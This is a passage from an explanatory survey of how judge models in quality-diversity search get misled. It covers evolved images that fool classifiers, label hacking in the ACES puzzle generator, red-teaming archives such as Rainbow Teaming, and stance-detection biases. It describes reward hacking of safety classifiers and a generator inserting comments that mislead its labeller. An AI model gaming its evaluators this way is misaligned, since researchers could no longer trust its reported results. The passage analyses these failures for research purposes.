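The first test compared pairs of networks that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. The second network gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the evolved CPPN images for photograph classes and 46.0% of those for digits. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images for photograph classes and 27.3% of those for digits.

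Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images that had evolved against GoogLeNet, another network trained on ImageNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those that had evolved against AlexNet. A held-out judge of a different design would have given a different label to about four in five images, while a near-copy of the original judge would have done so for only about one in three. Even so, 20% agreement is high for images that people can't recognise, since random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Some of the misleading features clearly came from the training data, which all these networks shared.

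Nguyen and colleagues also ran the search against three networks at once, using their average confidence as the score. After 4,000 generations, the median score was 65.2%. The median for AlexNet alone was higher, at 88.11%, but that search ran for 1,000 more generations. Adding judges made the search harder but didn't prevent the failure, since images for 231 of the 1,000 classes still scored at least 90%.

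### Retraining the classifier on the images that fooled it

To correct the classifier's mistakes, Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, filled it with images from earlier searches, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the search again on that network.

The digit experiment trained 14 new networks, starting with 6,000 fooling images in the training set and adding 1,000 more in each later round. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones. Median confidence in these new images dropped to 72.5% for one network and 76.1% for another, but rose again to 99.15% for the last. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed, so a test on ordinary digits would not have revealed the problem.

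Retraining worked much better for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as a normal class contains, and the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect retraining helped more here because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

They then gave the new network 70 images from PicBreeder, which people had bred and named. It put 45 of them in the class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues count these as correct, because CPPNs did produce the images, and conclude that the network had learned features common to CPPN images. This is a serious drawback for filling an archive, because the retrained classifier had partly learned to detect how an image was made instead of whether it showed the object, so it would also reject recognisable images from the same generator. A descriptor judge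 retrained on mislabelled texts could likewise learn to reject the generator's style and, with it, many texts that really do oppose compulsory voting.

### Puzzles sorted by programming skill

*ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to generate Python programming puzzles that require different skills. Each puzzle has a program f that checks an answer and a program g that supplies one, and it is valid if f(g()) returns True. In one example from P3, an existing collection of puzzles, the task is to split the digits of 8^88 into strings of eight characters. f joins the strings, compares the result with the number, and checks the length of each string.

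Pourcel and colleagues chose ten skills, including string manipulation, recursion and dynamic programming, and problems with trees and graphs. Since a puzzle may or may not need each skill, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, and each one is a cell. The search works as follows:

1. Choose one of the 1,024 combinations at random as the target.
2. Find three example puzzles whose labels are closest to the target, two from the puzzles generated so far and one from P3.
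3. Give the generator the target and the examples, and ask for a new puzzle with a solution.
4. Run the code and discard the puzzle if the solution fails.
5. Ask a labeller, which is the descriptor judge here, which of the ten skills the puzzle requires, and file the puzzle in the corresponding cell.

The descriptor is measured, because the labeller's answer determines the cell even if that answer differs from the target. The generator and the labeller were both GPT-3.5, with different prompts.

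ACES isolates the descriptor judge unusually well because only the skill labels depend on a model's opinion. A Python interpreter checks whether a puzzle is valid, so persuasive wording cannot get a bad solution accepted, and this version of the method has no quality judge. A later version, *ACES* by Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2024), looks for difficult puzzles as well as diverse ones, but it measures difficulty by how often a model fails to solve a puzzle, not by a model's opinion.

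GPT-3.5 could mislabel puzzles even outside a quality-diversity search. It labelled the 8^88 puzzle as requiring string manipulation, sorting and searching, and counting and combinatorics, but the printed solution only cuts a string into pieces. The counting label is arguable, but nothing in the solution sorts or searches.

### Comments that named the skills

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Pourcel and colleagues report a failure they call label hacking. In preliminary experiments, the generator listed skills in a puzzle's description, and the labeller assigned those skills although the puzzle didn't require them. The search then used the mislabelled puzzles too often as examples for generating new ones.

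The rule for choosing examples helps explain this. Suppose an archive holds 100 puzzles with the single label "string manipulation", and one more string puzzle whose description mentions trees and recursion. The labeller puts this puzzle in the cell for trees and recursion. The search measures closeness by counting the skills on which two combinations differ, so the mislabelled puzzle is closer than the other 100 to exactly half of the 1,024 targets and appears in half of all prompts. If the search drew its two generated examples at random, the puzzle would appear in about 2% of prompts. The rule is meant to favour rare labels in this way, and a correctly labelled puzzle in that cell would also appear in half of all prompts. But rare labels are also the ones most often wrong.

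Dharna and colleagues retell the story in their 2026 collection of surprising AI behaviour, and their version differs from the original in several details.

| | Pourcel and colleagues, 2024 revision | Dharna and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of skills | 20 | 10 |
| Where it happened | Preliminary experiments | An ablation that started from only three puzzles |
| Where the skills were named | The puzzle's description | A comment before the code |
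| Reported effect | Mislabelled puzzles served too often as examples | Most cells filled, with code unrelated to their labels |
| Remedy | A separately written description, which the labeller still reads | The labeller reads only the solution code |

Most of these differences are probably harmless. The 2023 system had ten skills, so the failure may well date from that stage of the project. Python programmers often describe a function in comment-like text at the top of it, so both accounts could mean the same thing. The three starting puzzles also fit the mechanism, because with so few correctly labelled examples near most targets, a single mislabelled puzzle would enter a great many prompts. Dharna and colleagues contacted some of the researchers whose stories they collected, which may be how they learned about the ablation. They put researchers' own words in block quotes, and this anecdote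 has none.

The two remedies are different. In the version by Pourcel and colleagues, the labeller still reads a description, but the generator no longer writes it along with the puzzle. This helps if the model that writes the description works from the code and doesn't know the target, because the skill names in the generator's instructions then can't pass directly into the text the labeller reads. In the retelling, the labeller gets no description.

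Showing only the solution removes more of the misleading text, but it also removes useful information. A solution to the 8^88 puzzle could just list the ten strings, and a labeller shown only that list could not tell which skills the puzzle requires. Function and variable names in the code can also mislead. Pourcel and colleagues found that their labeller sometimes took words too literally and called something a "set problem" because the code used Python's set function.

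Both remedies depend on comments having no effect on what a program does, so that removing them leaves the puzzle unchanged. Essays have no equivalent text that can be removed without changing the essay. In an essay on compulsory voting, the phrase "As a firm opponent of compulsory voting" is part of the essay, and if the essay is honest, it may be one of the best signs of the writer's stance.

### What Pourcel and colleagues measured

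Neither account gives the number of puzzles mislabelled because of such comments, and Dharna and colleagues give no figure for their claim that most cells filled up. The failure is credible because the people who built the system reported it and changed their method in response, but the evidence for its size is anecdotal.

The 2024 revision measures the accuracy of the labeller in the finished system, where Llama 3 70B wrote the puzzles, the descriptions and the labels. Pourcel and colleagues labelled 60 puzzles by hand, using the new list of 20 skills, and treated their own labels as the truth. By this standard, 29% of the skills the model assigned were wrong (a precision of 0.71), and it missed a quarter of the skills the researchers had assigned (a recall of 0.75). The researchers add that it always found the most obvious skill and almost never gave a completely irrelevant one.

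This is reassuring about gross mislabelling like that in the anecdote, where comments had produced labels unrelated to the code, but less reassuring about whether puzzles were in the right cells. Puzzles usually got two or three labels, and a puzzle is in the right cell only if the whole combination is right. If errors were independent, all the assigned skills would be correct for about 50% of puzzles with two labels and 36% of those with three. Counting skills that the labeller missed would lower the share of puzzles in the right cell further. A teacher looking for a recursion puzzle could use such an archive, but one who needs a puzzle that uses only recursion and geometry would need to check each puzzle first.

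These errors also affect the reported diversity. ACES filled up to 700 cells, far more than the methods Pourcel and colleagues compared it with. They acknowledge that the generator might still be exploiting the labeller despite their precautions. To check, they embedded all the puzzles with two models that ACES hadn't used during the search and calculated the average distance between puzzles. This distance was also greater for ACES than for the other methods.

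The result makes it unlikely that ACES was producing near-identical code under different labels. It doesn't show that the labels are correct, because puzzles can differ in many ways unrelated to the labeled skills. An archive could hold 700 very different string puzzles, most of them falsely labeled, and still score well on average distance.

### Did the search find the trick, or did the generator repeat its prompt?

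For the evolved images, the search found the features that misled the classifier. The generator was random mutation, which had no instructions to repeat, and it started from noise or very simple patterns. The classifier's confidence rose only because the archive kept the images that scored higher.

Dharna and colleagues write that the ACES generator "learned to hallucinate diversity" and describe its comments as lies, which overstates the evidence. The generator's weights didn't change, and nothing in their account suggests that it received information about how the labeller made its decisions. But its prompt did name the target skills and, in the 2023 paper, asked for a puzzle "that would be labeled with the target semantic vector". A comment naming those skills does almost exactly what that instruction asks.

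An even simpler explanation is that a comment about trees and recursion may just be left over from the request. Language models, like programmers, routinely describe what their code is for, so they can produce such a comment without any search.

The search could still have made things much worse through inheritance, as Pourcel and colleagues' remark about examples suggests. The likeliest account is that the generator produced the first false comments by repeating its instructions and that the archive then spread them, but the published evidence doesn't say how much each contributed. Four fairly cheap tests would help to separate them:

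| Test | If the generator merely repeats its prompt | If the search spreads the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Count false skill comments over the course of a run | The share is high from the start and stays level | The share rises |
| Keep the targets, but always use the same human-written examples | The share hardly changes | The share stays at its initial level instead of rising |
| Keep the archive, but don't tell the generator the target | Such comments almost disappear | They spread once one has appeared by chance |
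| Hide comments from the labeller, but leave them in the examples | The share hardly changes | The share rises more slowly or not at all |

The last test is the most informative because it changes only whether a false comment can get a puzzle a rare label. The generator would still receive the target and could still copy comments from its examples. Anyone who applies the remedy from the retelling is already running half of this experiment and would only need to keep the comments and count them.

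Pourcel and colleagues have also built most of what the third test requires. One of their comparison methods, a version of an earlier algorithm called ELM, uses the same labels and the same kind of archive as ACES, but prompts the generator to modify an existing puzzle without naming a target. It filled far fewer cells than ACES. This could be because naming the target produces false labels, or because it helps the generator write puzzles that really are different, and the number of filled cells isn't enough to tell which.

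Hand-labelling 60 puzzles from each method would be more useful. At two or three labels per puzzle, that is roughly 150 labels per method, enough to detect a difference in precision of about ten percentage points. If ACES had clearly more false labels than ELM, the likely cause would be naming the target in the generator's prompt, and rewording the prompt might remove much of the problem. If false labels became more common over a run with both methods, a better prompt would only delay the problem.

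## What happens in red-teaming archives, where the label is assigned and not checked?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With a language model, the attacks are prompts, and an attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful response. Testers want many successful prompts of different kinds, so quality-diversity search is an obvious fit. Later work in this area builds on a method that assigns every prompt to a cell without checking that it belongs there. The generator in ACES misled its descriptor judge. This method has no such judge to mislead, but it also can't detect a prompt that doesn't fit its cell.

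### How Rainbow Teaming fills a cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used an archive with ten rows and ten columns. One axis is the risk category, which is the type of harm (fraud, for example), and the other is the style of the prompt (slang, for example). Each round has six steps:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive as the parent.
2. Choose the cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
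3. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, first for the cell's risk category and then for its style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the model under test and collect the response.
6. Have a judge compare this response with the response to the cell's current prompt, and keep whichever prompt got the more harmful one.

In QDAIF, a model would read the new text after step 3 and assign it to a cell. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell beforehand instead: classifiers can be inaccurate, the generator might otherwise neglect whole categories, and the search can concentrate on cells that still need better prompts.

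Only the first of these is a reason not to check. ACES also names a target for each puzzle, but still has a labeller read the result. Even an inaccurate classifier can be useful. If the generator follows its instructions 80% of the time and a classifier correctly tells whether a prompt fits its cell 80% of the time, discarding the prompts it rejects would raise the share that fit from 80% to 94%, while removing about a third of all candidates. This assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, which would not be true if the generator wrote the label into the prompt and the classifier relied on it.

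When labels aren't checked, coverage doesn't measure anything about the prompts. An empty cell accepts the first prompt written for it that passes the similarity filter, so all 100 cells eventually fill, whatever the generator writes.

Samvelyan and colleagues also applied the method to trivia questions, with an archive of 400 cells for ten topics, ten lengths and four question words. They assigned the topic and question word, but measured the length by counting characters. Coverage was 97% when the generator varied earlier questions and 90% when it wrote each question from scratch, with the gaps in the second version mainly among the short questions. Coverage could reveal this shortage because length was measured, but it couldn't have revealed a shortage of questions on an assigned topic such as food.

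### Prompts that drift out of their category

The judge in step 6 receives only the two responses, with instructions to pick the more harmful one. The instructions don't mention the cell's risk category or style. If the generator writes about a different kind of harm from the one assigned, and the tested model is easier to provoke on that harm, the prompt has an advantage over one that kept to the assigned category.

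The same thing could happen in an assigned version of the voting archive. Suppose the search asks for texts strongly against compulsory voting, but one in five candidates defends it. If the generator writes better defences than attacks, so that a defence wins four out of five comparisons with an attack, the cell will hold a defence about half the time. Competition within the cell would then have raised the share of wrong texts from 20% to 50% without any judge misreading a text. Rainbow Teaming runs long enough for this to happen, since 2,000 rounds of 32 candidates, with about a quarter discarded for similarity, give each cell nearly 500 candidates on average.

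Samvelyan and colleagues did check one of the two labels indirectly, after the search. They used GPT-4 to judge whether a response was unsafe in any way, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge whether it violated the risk category of the prompt's cell. In one experiment, the attack success rate was 92% with GPT-4 and 89% with Llama Guard. If many prompts had drifted into other categories, the Llama Guard rate should have been much lower.

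That is fairly good evidence that most prompts produced the intended kind of harm, but the categories overlap, so one response can count for several of them. Llama Guard also makes mistakes. On 100 pairs of prompts and responses, it agreed with human annotators 78% of the time, compared with about 61% expected by chance, given how often each called responses unsafe. The annotators, who were four of the paper's authors, agreed with each other 83% of the time. They marked only whether each response was acceptable, so this comparison tested the measure of success but not the labels.

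Neither success metric measures the prompt's style. A prompt that didn't match its assigned style would stay in the archive as long as its response was harmful enough.

### A classifier that mistook safe responses for unsafe ones

Dharna and colleagues quote Mikayel Samvelyan's account of an early version of Rainbow Teaming, which used a different quality judge. The fitness score was a safety classifier's probability of "unsafe". The search found prompts that provoked the tested model, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that both the model and the classifier handled them badly. The classifier began to call safe responses unsafe, and the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work.

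His account doesn't explain how a strange prompt could affect a verdict on the response. The classifier may have been given both the prompt and the response, or the strange prompts may have produced strange but harmless responses. Hiding the prompt from the judge would protect it only in the first case.

Dharna and colleagues compare this case with ACES, but in ACES the misled model was the descriptor judge. The classifier here decided how well an attack worked, so it was a quality judge, and Samvelyan does not mention wrong categories. This case shows that an archive can fill up with a judge's errors, but it is not a second example of a misled descriptor judge.

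The team replaced the classifier with the pairwise judge from step 6, a general-purpose Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. It compares the two responses several times, with their order swapped, and the majority verdict decides the result.

Samvelyan and colleagues later compared the two approaches, using Llama Guard's score in the score-based version. Llama Guard rated the prompts from that version as more successful than those from the pairwise version, but GPT-4, which had no part in either search, rated them as less successful. When Samvelyan and colleagues read the prompts, they also found the score-based ones worse. They interpret the result as reward hacking, which would be expected to produce a gain only on the judge used in the search. They plot the success rates without stating the final values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

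The experiment doesn't show that comparing is safer than scoring, because the two versions also used different models. Llama 2 70B might have been harder to mislead than Llama Guard even if it had given scores. A fairer test would use the same model for both.

Samvelyan and colleagues give a second argument for pairwise comparisons. Llama Guard's score can't go above 1, and once most cells were close to that limit, the archive hardly changed. With the pairwise judge, prompts kept replacing each other to the end, and the researchers take this as a sign of continuing improvement. It could also be noise. If two responses are equally harmful and the judge picks between them more or less at random, replacements will continue indefinitely without improving the archive.

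The cybersecurity experiment shows how inaccurate a quality judge can be even when its scores are perfect. Two language models examined each response in turn, and the second decided whether it was malicious. By this standard, every prompt in every archive succeeded. Human experts then rated the archives from one run.

| Model under test | Success according to the automatic evaluator | Success according to human experts |
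|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The evaluator's results were furthest from the experts' on responses written by Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, the same two models that did the judging. This may be a coincidence, since they are also the two larger models and there are only four rows, but it is a good reason not to let a model judge its own output.

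Again, these errors concern quality. The experts' success rates don't measure whether the prompts belonged to the types of cyberattack their cells were supposed to represent.

### One prompt in many cells

An archive can also have correct labels and still offer little variety. Samvelyan and colleagues noticed that the search could fill several cells with almost the same prompt, changing only the words that name the harm. To prevent this, their similarity filter (step 4) discards a new prompt if its BLEU score against its parent is above 0.6. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The filter removed about 24% of new prompts.

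To find out what the filter does, they also ran the search without it. They measured repetition with self-BLEU, which compares each prompt with the others in the archive and approaches 1 when the wording is nearly identical.

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to GPT-4 | 92% | 98% |
| Success according to Llama Guard, in the assigned category | 89% | 97% |
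| Self-BLEU | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Without the filter, the archive had higher success rates and the same 100 labels, but its prompts were nearly copies of each other. Anyone who looked only at success and coverage would have preferred it.

The Llama Guard row suggests that most of these near-copies were labelled correctly, at least by risk category. Swapping one phrase apparently changed the kind of harm in the response. A perfect descriptor judge would therefore have accepted them, so more careful label checks would not have kept them out. Whether the near-copies are a problem depends on what the archive is for. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that a prompt which works in every category reveals a general weakness in the tested model, but that single weakness appears in the archive as a hundred separate ones.

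Reuse also helps the method work. Rainbow Teaming did better than a version in which each cell could only improve its own prompt, because an attack that succeeds in one category often needs only small changes to succeed in another. The filter has to allow this reuse while preventing copying, and a threshold on shared wording separates the two only crudely. The filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can still closely resemble each other. A paraphrase with new vocabulary also passes easily, even if the idea hasn't changed.

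A fine-tuning experiment gives some idea of how many of a model's weaknesses these archives find. Samvelyan and colleagues made 15 archives and trained the tested model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. On the prompts from the other three, the success rate according to GPT-4 fell from 92% to 2.6%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, the final success rate fell by only half. The three held-out archives were evidently much like the 12 used for training, and a new search could still find attacks that the training had not prepared the model for. Part of the difference must come from the new search adapting to the retrained model, but 1,500 prompts that covered every cell 15 times had still missed many of the model's weaknesses.

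### Do later systems check the labels?

Two systems from 2025 build on Rainbow Teaming and differ on this point.

| | How a prompt gets its cell | Check on the risk category | Check on the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | The search chooses it beforehand | Only after the run, through Llama Guard's measure of success | None |
| RainbowPlus | The search chooses it beforehand | None among the steps of the search | None among the steps of the search |
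| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Judges label the finished prompt and response | A classifier labels it during the search | A language model labels it during the search |

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts instead of one. Its generator writes a batch of candidates for the chosen cell, a BLEU filter removes near-duplicates, and a safety classifier scores the responses. Every prompt that scores above 0.6 enters the cell. It relies on examples in the generator's instructions to make prompts match their labels.

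Since prompts don't compete for a single place, stray ones can't crowd out the others as they could in the voting example, but they also never leave the archive. One set of runs produced archives with 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, so any errors would be far more numerous too. Dang and colleagues report about the same diversity for both methods, but they measured self-BLEU on only one prompt per cell because it takes so long to compute. They therefore didn't test whether the hundred or so prompts within a cell differ from each other.

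RainbowPlus also goes back to scoring each response separately, the approach that had gone wrong in the early version of Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues chose it because pairwise comparisons take a lot of compute when a cell holds many prompts. They used a small version of Llama Guard 3 during the search and a larger one to measure success afterwards. The larger classifier confirmed between 40% and 89% of the prompts in the full archives, depending on the tested model and the starting data, although the small one had already approved nearly all of them. Some of the shortfall may come from chance, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The rest is error by the quality judge, and the judge's true error may be larger because two versions of the same classifier are likely to share some mistakes.

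*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* brings back the descriptor judges. Llama Guard 3 determines the risk category from the prompt and the response, and a general-purpose language model (GPT-4.1 in the main experiments) determines the style from the prompt alone. These labels decide where a prompt goes. Unlike the other systems, this one trains its generators, which are copies of the small model GPT-2, and the labels are part of the reward. For a prompt x, a response y and a requested combination of category c and style s, the reward is the average over responses of

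p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)

where r is the classifier's probability that the response is unsafe. Suppose the response scores 0.9 for harm and 0.9 for the category, but the judge gives the requested style a probability of only 0.3. The reward is then 0.243. If the generator finds wording that raises the style probability to 0.9, the reward triples to 0.729, even if the response stays exactly the same.

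This puts much more pressure on the descriptor judge than ordinary MAP-Elites does, because every increase in the judge's confidence earns a reward, and training makes the generator produce more of whatever earned it. The style judge is easier to mislead than the category judge because it reads only the generator's text, while the category judge also reads a response from a different model.

By these labels, the system filled 97% to 99% of its cells. A comparison method that used the same kind of training, but without the labels in its reward, filled 75% to 81%. The higher coverage also accounts for most of the gain in QD score:

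| Model under test | Increase in QD score | Increase in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 23% |

For Llama and Gemma, coverage rose more than the QD score, so the average prompt in a filled cell was slightly less effective than with the comparison method. The advantage for these two models comes entirely from filling more cells, and the count of filled cells is only accurate if the descriptor judges are right. The generators may have learned to write in all the requested styles, or partly to write text that GPT-4.1 labels as those styles. Coverage would rise in either case, and the main text reports no human check of the labels. The paper acknowledges that relying on a closed commercial model to label style makes false labels hard to diagnose.

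Its earlier stages suggest how much an assigned archive might overstate its coverage. Before the reward-based training, the researchers trained generators to write prompts for a requested combination of category and style. These prompts covered 70% to 83% of the cells according to the judges' labels, but an archive that filed each prompt under the requested combination could have reported 100%. The missing cells don't translate directly into an error rate for Rainbow Teaming, which used a far larger model as its generator, and some of them may reflect the judges' mistakes.

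## How can a text be classed as holding a stance or value that it does not hold?

A text's stance is usually harder to recognize than its use of slang, because both sides of a debate use the same words. The phrase "forcing people to vote" could come from an opponent of compulsory voting, a supporter answering that opponent, or a journalist describing their argument. Opponents probably use it most, so a judge that relies on it will often classify ordinary opinion pieces correctly, but it will misclassify texts that contain the phrase without opposing compulsory voting.

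### What it takes to hold a stance

In the voting archive, a text is against compulsory voting if it asserts that the state should not require people to vote, gives reasons against such a requirement, and reaches a conclusion that follows from those reasons. "Follows" is meant loosely, since a poor argument against compulsory voting is still against it. A text fails this condition only if its reasons support a different conclusion. A bare "Compulsory voting is wrong" is a borderline case, because it asserts the position without giving reasons.

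A text can appear to assert a position when it only mentions it ("'Forced voting' is a common phrase in these debates"), attributes it to someone ("Libertarians say that a forced vote is worthless"), or announces it ("This essay will oppose compulsory voting"). An announcement only sets an expectation, and the rest of the essay may argue the opposite.

Researchers who study stance detection usually ask what stance a text's author holds, which is slightly different from asking what stance the text holds. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) defines the task as deciding from a text whether its author favours a given target, opposes it, or gives too little evidence for either. The target can be a person, a policy or an idea, and the text need not mention it. In one example, a tweet calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, and a reader can infer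 that its author is probably against Donald Trump.

That definition is about the person behind the text. A generated text has no such person, so a reader of the archive can only ask what the text itself argues. If a real tweeter mentions belonging to a libertarian party, the remark is good evidence of their likely view of compulsory voting, but a generator could have put the same remark in front of any argument.

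### Naming a value and acting on it

Hardly anyone writes against freedom or fairness, so a value word is even weaker evidence of a text's position than a slogan is. Supporters and opponents of compulsory voting may both praise freedom, but they differ in what they choose when freedom conflicts with something else.

An invented example is "Freedom means a great deal to me, but equal representation matters more, so I would fine people who don't vote." This sentence names freedom first and most warmly, but decides against it. A judge that looked for the most prominent value word might well put it in an archive cell for texts that value freedom most, where it would not belong.

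Schwartz's widely used theory of basic values fits this view. It arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible motives next to each other and competing ones on opposite sides. Self-direction, for example, means independent thought and action, while conformity means restraining oneself to follow social norms. If a text praises both, readers learn little about its priorities unless it also shows which value should give way when the two conflict.

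### Judging stance from tone alone

Researchers were studying tone as a possible shortcut before language models became judges. Much of this work goes back to a competition among nineteen teams, which Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) describe in *SemEval-2016 Task 6*. It used 4,163 tweets about five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion.

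The organisers also had people label the tone of each tweet as positive, negative or neither. This let Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko calculate how well a system would score if given the correct tone of every tweet and no other information. For each target, the system could treat positive tweets as support and negative ones as opposition, or the reverse, whichever scored better. The scores below combine precision and recall for the labels "favour" and "against".

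| Method | Score, averaged over the five targets |
|---|---|
| Always give the target's most common label | 40.1 |
| Perfect knowledge of tone | 53.1 |
| Winner of the competition | 56.0 |
| Classifier using only words and letter sequences | 58.0 |

Predicting stance from perfect knowledge of tone came within three points of the winning system, so a stance classifier could have been among the better ones of its time without considering what a tweet was for or against. But tone was much more useful for some targets than for others. For Hillary Clinton, it scored 62.2, while always guessing the most common label scored 36.8. For abortion, the scores were 41.3 and 40.3. Compulsory voting is a policy, like legal abortion, so tone may be a poor guide there too.

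The relationship between sentiment and stance can also reverse. Tweets about atheism were mostly positive in tone but mostly against atheism, presumably because many praised God instead of criticising atheists.

About a third of the tweets expressed an opinion about something other than the target. When the word-based classifier was also given whether each tweet named the target, it scored 37.9 on these tweets, compared with 62.5 on tweets about the target itself. A text that attacks politicians to defend compulsory voting is a similar case.

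### Guessing the stance without seeing the target

In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) tested how much stance classifiers rely on the target, the subject of the stance. They trained BERT, an earlier and much smaller kind of language model, to label the stance of tweets without being given the target. On the SemEval tweets, it was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% when it was given the target and 57.2% for always choosing the most common label.

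Part of this success is legitimate, because the model could often infer the target from the text. A tweet about foetuses, for example, is probably about abortion. But if the label hardly changes when the target is removed, the model may not be judging the stance towards that target.

On a larger dataset about company mergers, the target-blind model had an average F1 score of 0.72, the same as the model that saw the target, and human experts reached about 0.74. When Kaushal and colleagues trained both models on health-care mergers and tested them on an entertainment merger, the scores fell to 0.35 without the target and 0.43 with it. The models' training was evidently of limited use outside its original subject.

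Kaushal and colleagues then rebuilt the merger dataset so that the same tweet appeared with different targets and different correct answers. Some new targets were negations of old ones, so a tweet that supported the merger now opposed its negation. On the new data, the target-blind model scored 0.26, barely above the 0.22 for random guessing. The model given the target scored 0.51, which shows some ability to relate the tweet to the target, but much less than the original score of 0.72 suggested.

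Every text in the voting archive concerns the same question, so a judge that ignored the question and labelled every angry text "against" would be hard to notice from its labels alone.

These results don't transfer directly to a general-purpose language model. BERT learned its shortcuts from the training half of each dataset, and a model that only receives a prompt has had no such training. It may still have learned similar associations from ordinary writing, since angry people are often against something.

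### Tone and larger language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, looked for an association between tone and stance in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. They divided three datasets by tone and measured recall for each stance, the share of texts with that stance that the model labelled correctly. Both models too often labelled positive texts "support" and negative texts "against".

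Li and colleagues measured the problem by calculating the standard deviation of recall across stances within each tone. A model that recognised every stance equally well would score zero. On the SemEval tweets, Llama 2 scored 17.8 percentage points and GPT-3.5 scored 27.1. They also tried a prompt that warned the models not to rely on tone, but it made the imbalance worse in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review of the field, still describes reducing such biases as an emerging area of work.

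Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, found a similar pattern in political news. The study compared how GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and experts at the news-rating organisation AllSides labelled 9,830 articles as left, centre or right. It estimated how far each label depended on the article's tone towards particular topics. The table shows the effect on the labels of moving from fairly negative to fairly positive coverage in articles about Donald Trump. A value of 1 would mean a shift from left to centre or from centre to right.

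| Who labelled the article | F1 score against the experts | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the task | 72.5 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 50.1 | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt only | 54.6 | 0.316 |

The experts' shift narrowly missed statistical significance, but across several partisan topics the models that received only a prompt responded to tone roughly two to three times as strongly as the experts did. Tone is relevant, since warm coverage of Trump is some evidence of a right-wing view, but the models gave it too much weight.

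Chatterjee didn't rewrite any articles, so another feature correlated with tone could explain part of the effect. Llama also supplied the tone scores. If it misjudged an article's tone, it might have misjudged the article's politics in the same way, which would exaggerate the link between the two. This doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's result as easily. Both models are well behind the best models of 2026, and newer judges may be less sensitive to tone.

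### Topic words and slogans

Mohammad and colleagues collected tweets by searching for hashtags, including openly partisan ones such as #HillNo. They found it was "not uncommon" for a tweet with a seemingly favourable hashtag to oppose the target, so they removed the hashtags they had searched for and asked people to label the remaining text, rather than using the hashtags as labels.

Ordinary words and punctuation can signal a stance, much as slogans do. In the merger data, Kaushal and colleagues found that "block" appeared in about 22% of tweets that denied a merger would happen. In a dataset about rumours, more than 75% of the tweets labelled as queries contained a question mark, compared with 11% of the rest. Rules based on such cues can work well, but a rule that treats "block" as a sign of denial would misclassify "nothing will block this merger".

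The topic can also influence the label, regardless of what the text argues. Li and colleagues found that language models leaned towards different stances for different people and issues, which they call target preference bias. On a wide-ranging dataset, they measured this bias at 28.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 7.8 for Llama 2. If a judge leaned towards "for" whenever the subject was compulsory voting, it would push every text in the voting archive towards that label. Mildly opposed texts would end up in the middle, and it would be harder to fill the "strongly against" cells with texts that hold that stance.

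### Party names, personas and opening declarations

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) comes close to isolating the effect of a single cue, the name of a party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and prepared five versions of each. One version named no party, and the others attributed the same words to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Four language models then labelled each version's attitude to immigration.

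Naming the Greens made the label "positive" 13.9 percentage points more likely. Naming the Freedom Party made "negative" 17.2 points more likely and "positive" 15.9 points less likely. Nothing else in the statement changed, so the party name must have caused these differences.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A second statistical analysis, which allowed for differences between the statements, estimated the effect of the Green label at 45.6 points. The same kind of analysis gave 22 points for human coders in the original experiment. The human coders reacted only to the two parties at the extremes, while the models also reacted to the two in the centre.

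Whether the models were wrong depends on what the label is for. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, and knowing the party helps a reader guess what its politicians meant. In an archive, however, the generator would write the party name itself and could attach it to any policy.

The party experiment is also the closest evidence on opening declarations, although it doesn't test them. "As a firm opponent of compulsory voting" has the same position in the sentence as "We Greens", but it names the stance itself instead of a group associated with it, so its effect is probably at least as strong.

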